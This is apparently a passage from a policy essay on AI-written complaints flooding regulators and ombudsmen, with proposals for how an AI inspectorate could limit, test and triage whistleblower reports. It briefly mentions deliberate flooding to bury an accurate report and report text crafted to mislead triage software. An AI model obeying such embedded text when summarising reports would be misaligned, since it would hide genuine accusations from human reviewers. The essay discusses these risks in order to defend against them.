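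Several complaint offices say AI is adding to their workload. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. Most were inadmissible, and the office linked the increase to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Australia's financial complaints body received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, and said some of those written with AI were inaccurate or irrelevant, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.

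Longer reports can be as much of a problem as more reports. British local government lawyers say complaints are now up to ten times as long as before, and one ran to about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service says in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that its caseworkers have to check invented laws and past decisions. In a small sample, up to a third of people's responses to its initial assessments seemed largely AI-written.

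Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They looked at 2,288 government services and found 84 surges in demand that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of these cases. In almost all of the 84, people had used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the surges, since demand also rises for many other reasons.

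A few people can also overwhelm an office. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025 (44%, calculated), and over 14,000 the year before. The SEC doesn't say whether they used AI. Schmitz and colleagues warn that hostile groups could flood a service deliberately. A developer could do this to an inspectorate to bury one accurate report.

Discarding every report that looks machine-written would be a mistake. When complaints to the European Ombudsman surged in 2025, those within its mandate also rose, by 42%. Some people had used AI to help write their complaints, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. A laboratory employee also has a good reason to have AI rewrite a report, because colleagues might recognise the employee's writing style.

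A limit on how many reports each person can send would help against someone who sends 12,000 short ones, but a 200-page complaint calls for a word limit. Fees work quickly, but they keep out some people with good reasons to write, as Schmitz and colleagues point out. An inspectorate would probably do better with a short form, which could ask which training run the report concerns, when and where the run took place, and what record would confirm the report. People should be able to leave any field blank, since a frightened witness may know only one of these facts.

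### Can AI sort the reports?

Some offices are responding with AI of their own. The European Ombudsman recruited an AI officer and set up a taskforce to help reduce complaints outside its mandate, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that Wiltshire Council in England is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

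The Global Fund's investigators use AI to help assess complaints, summarise reports and transcribe interviews. One of their performance measures for 2026 is the efficiency they gain from AI and other technology. But a tool could save a lot of time while dismissing half of the true complaints, so the random re-examination should include reports that the tool scores low.

Because true reports of serious breaches are rare, it could take years to learn from real cases how many the tool misses. Staff could get an earlier indication by adding realistic test reports to the queue. If the tool ranked 10 of 50 test reports too low for anyone to read, the inspectorate would know it had a problem. Staff could test human readers the same way. However, they can only imitate the kinds of report they expect, and an important real report may look different.

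It seems safest to let AI group reports about the same event, translate them and point out details that can be checked, while a person decides which reports to set aside. A report could still contain text designed to mislead the software, so staff should sometimes compare the software's summaries with the original reports.

An AI inspectorate would also have a conflict of interest that the Global Fund doesn't. The best tool for sorting its reports might come from a developer that some of those reports accuse. If the inspectorate used that developer's online service, the accusations would pass through that company's computers. The inspectorate should run its sorting software on its own machines, even if that means using a weaker model.
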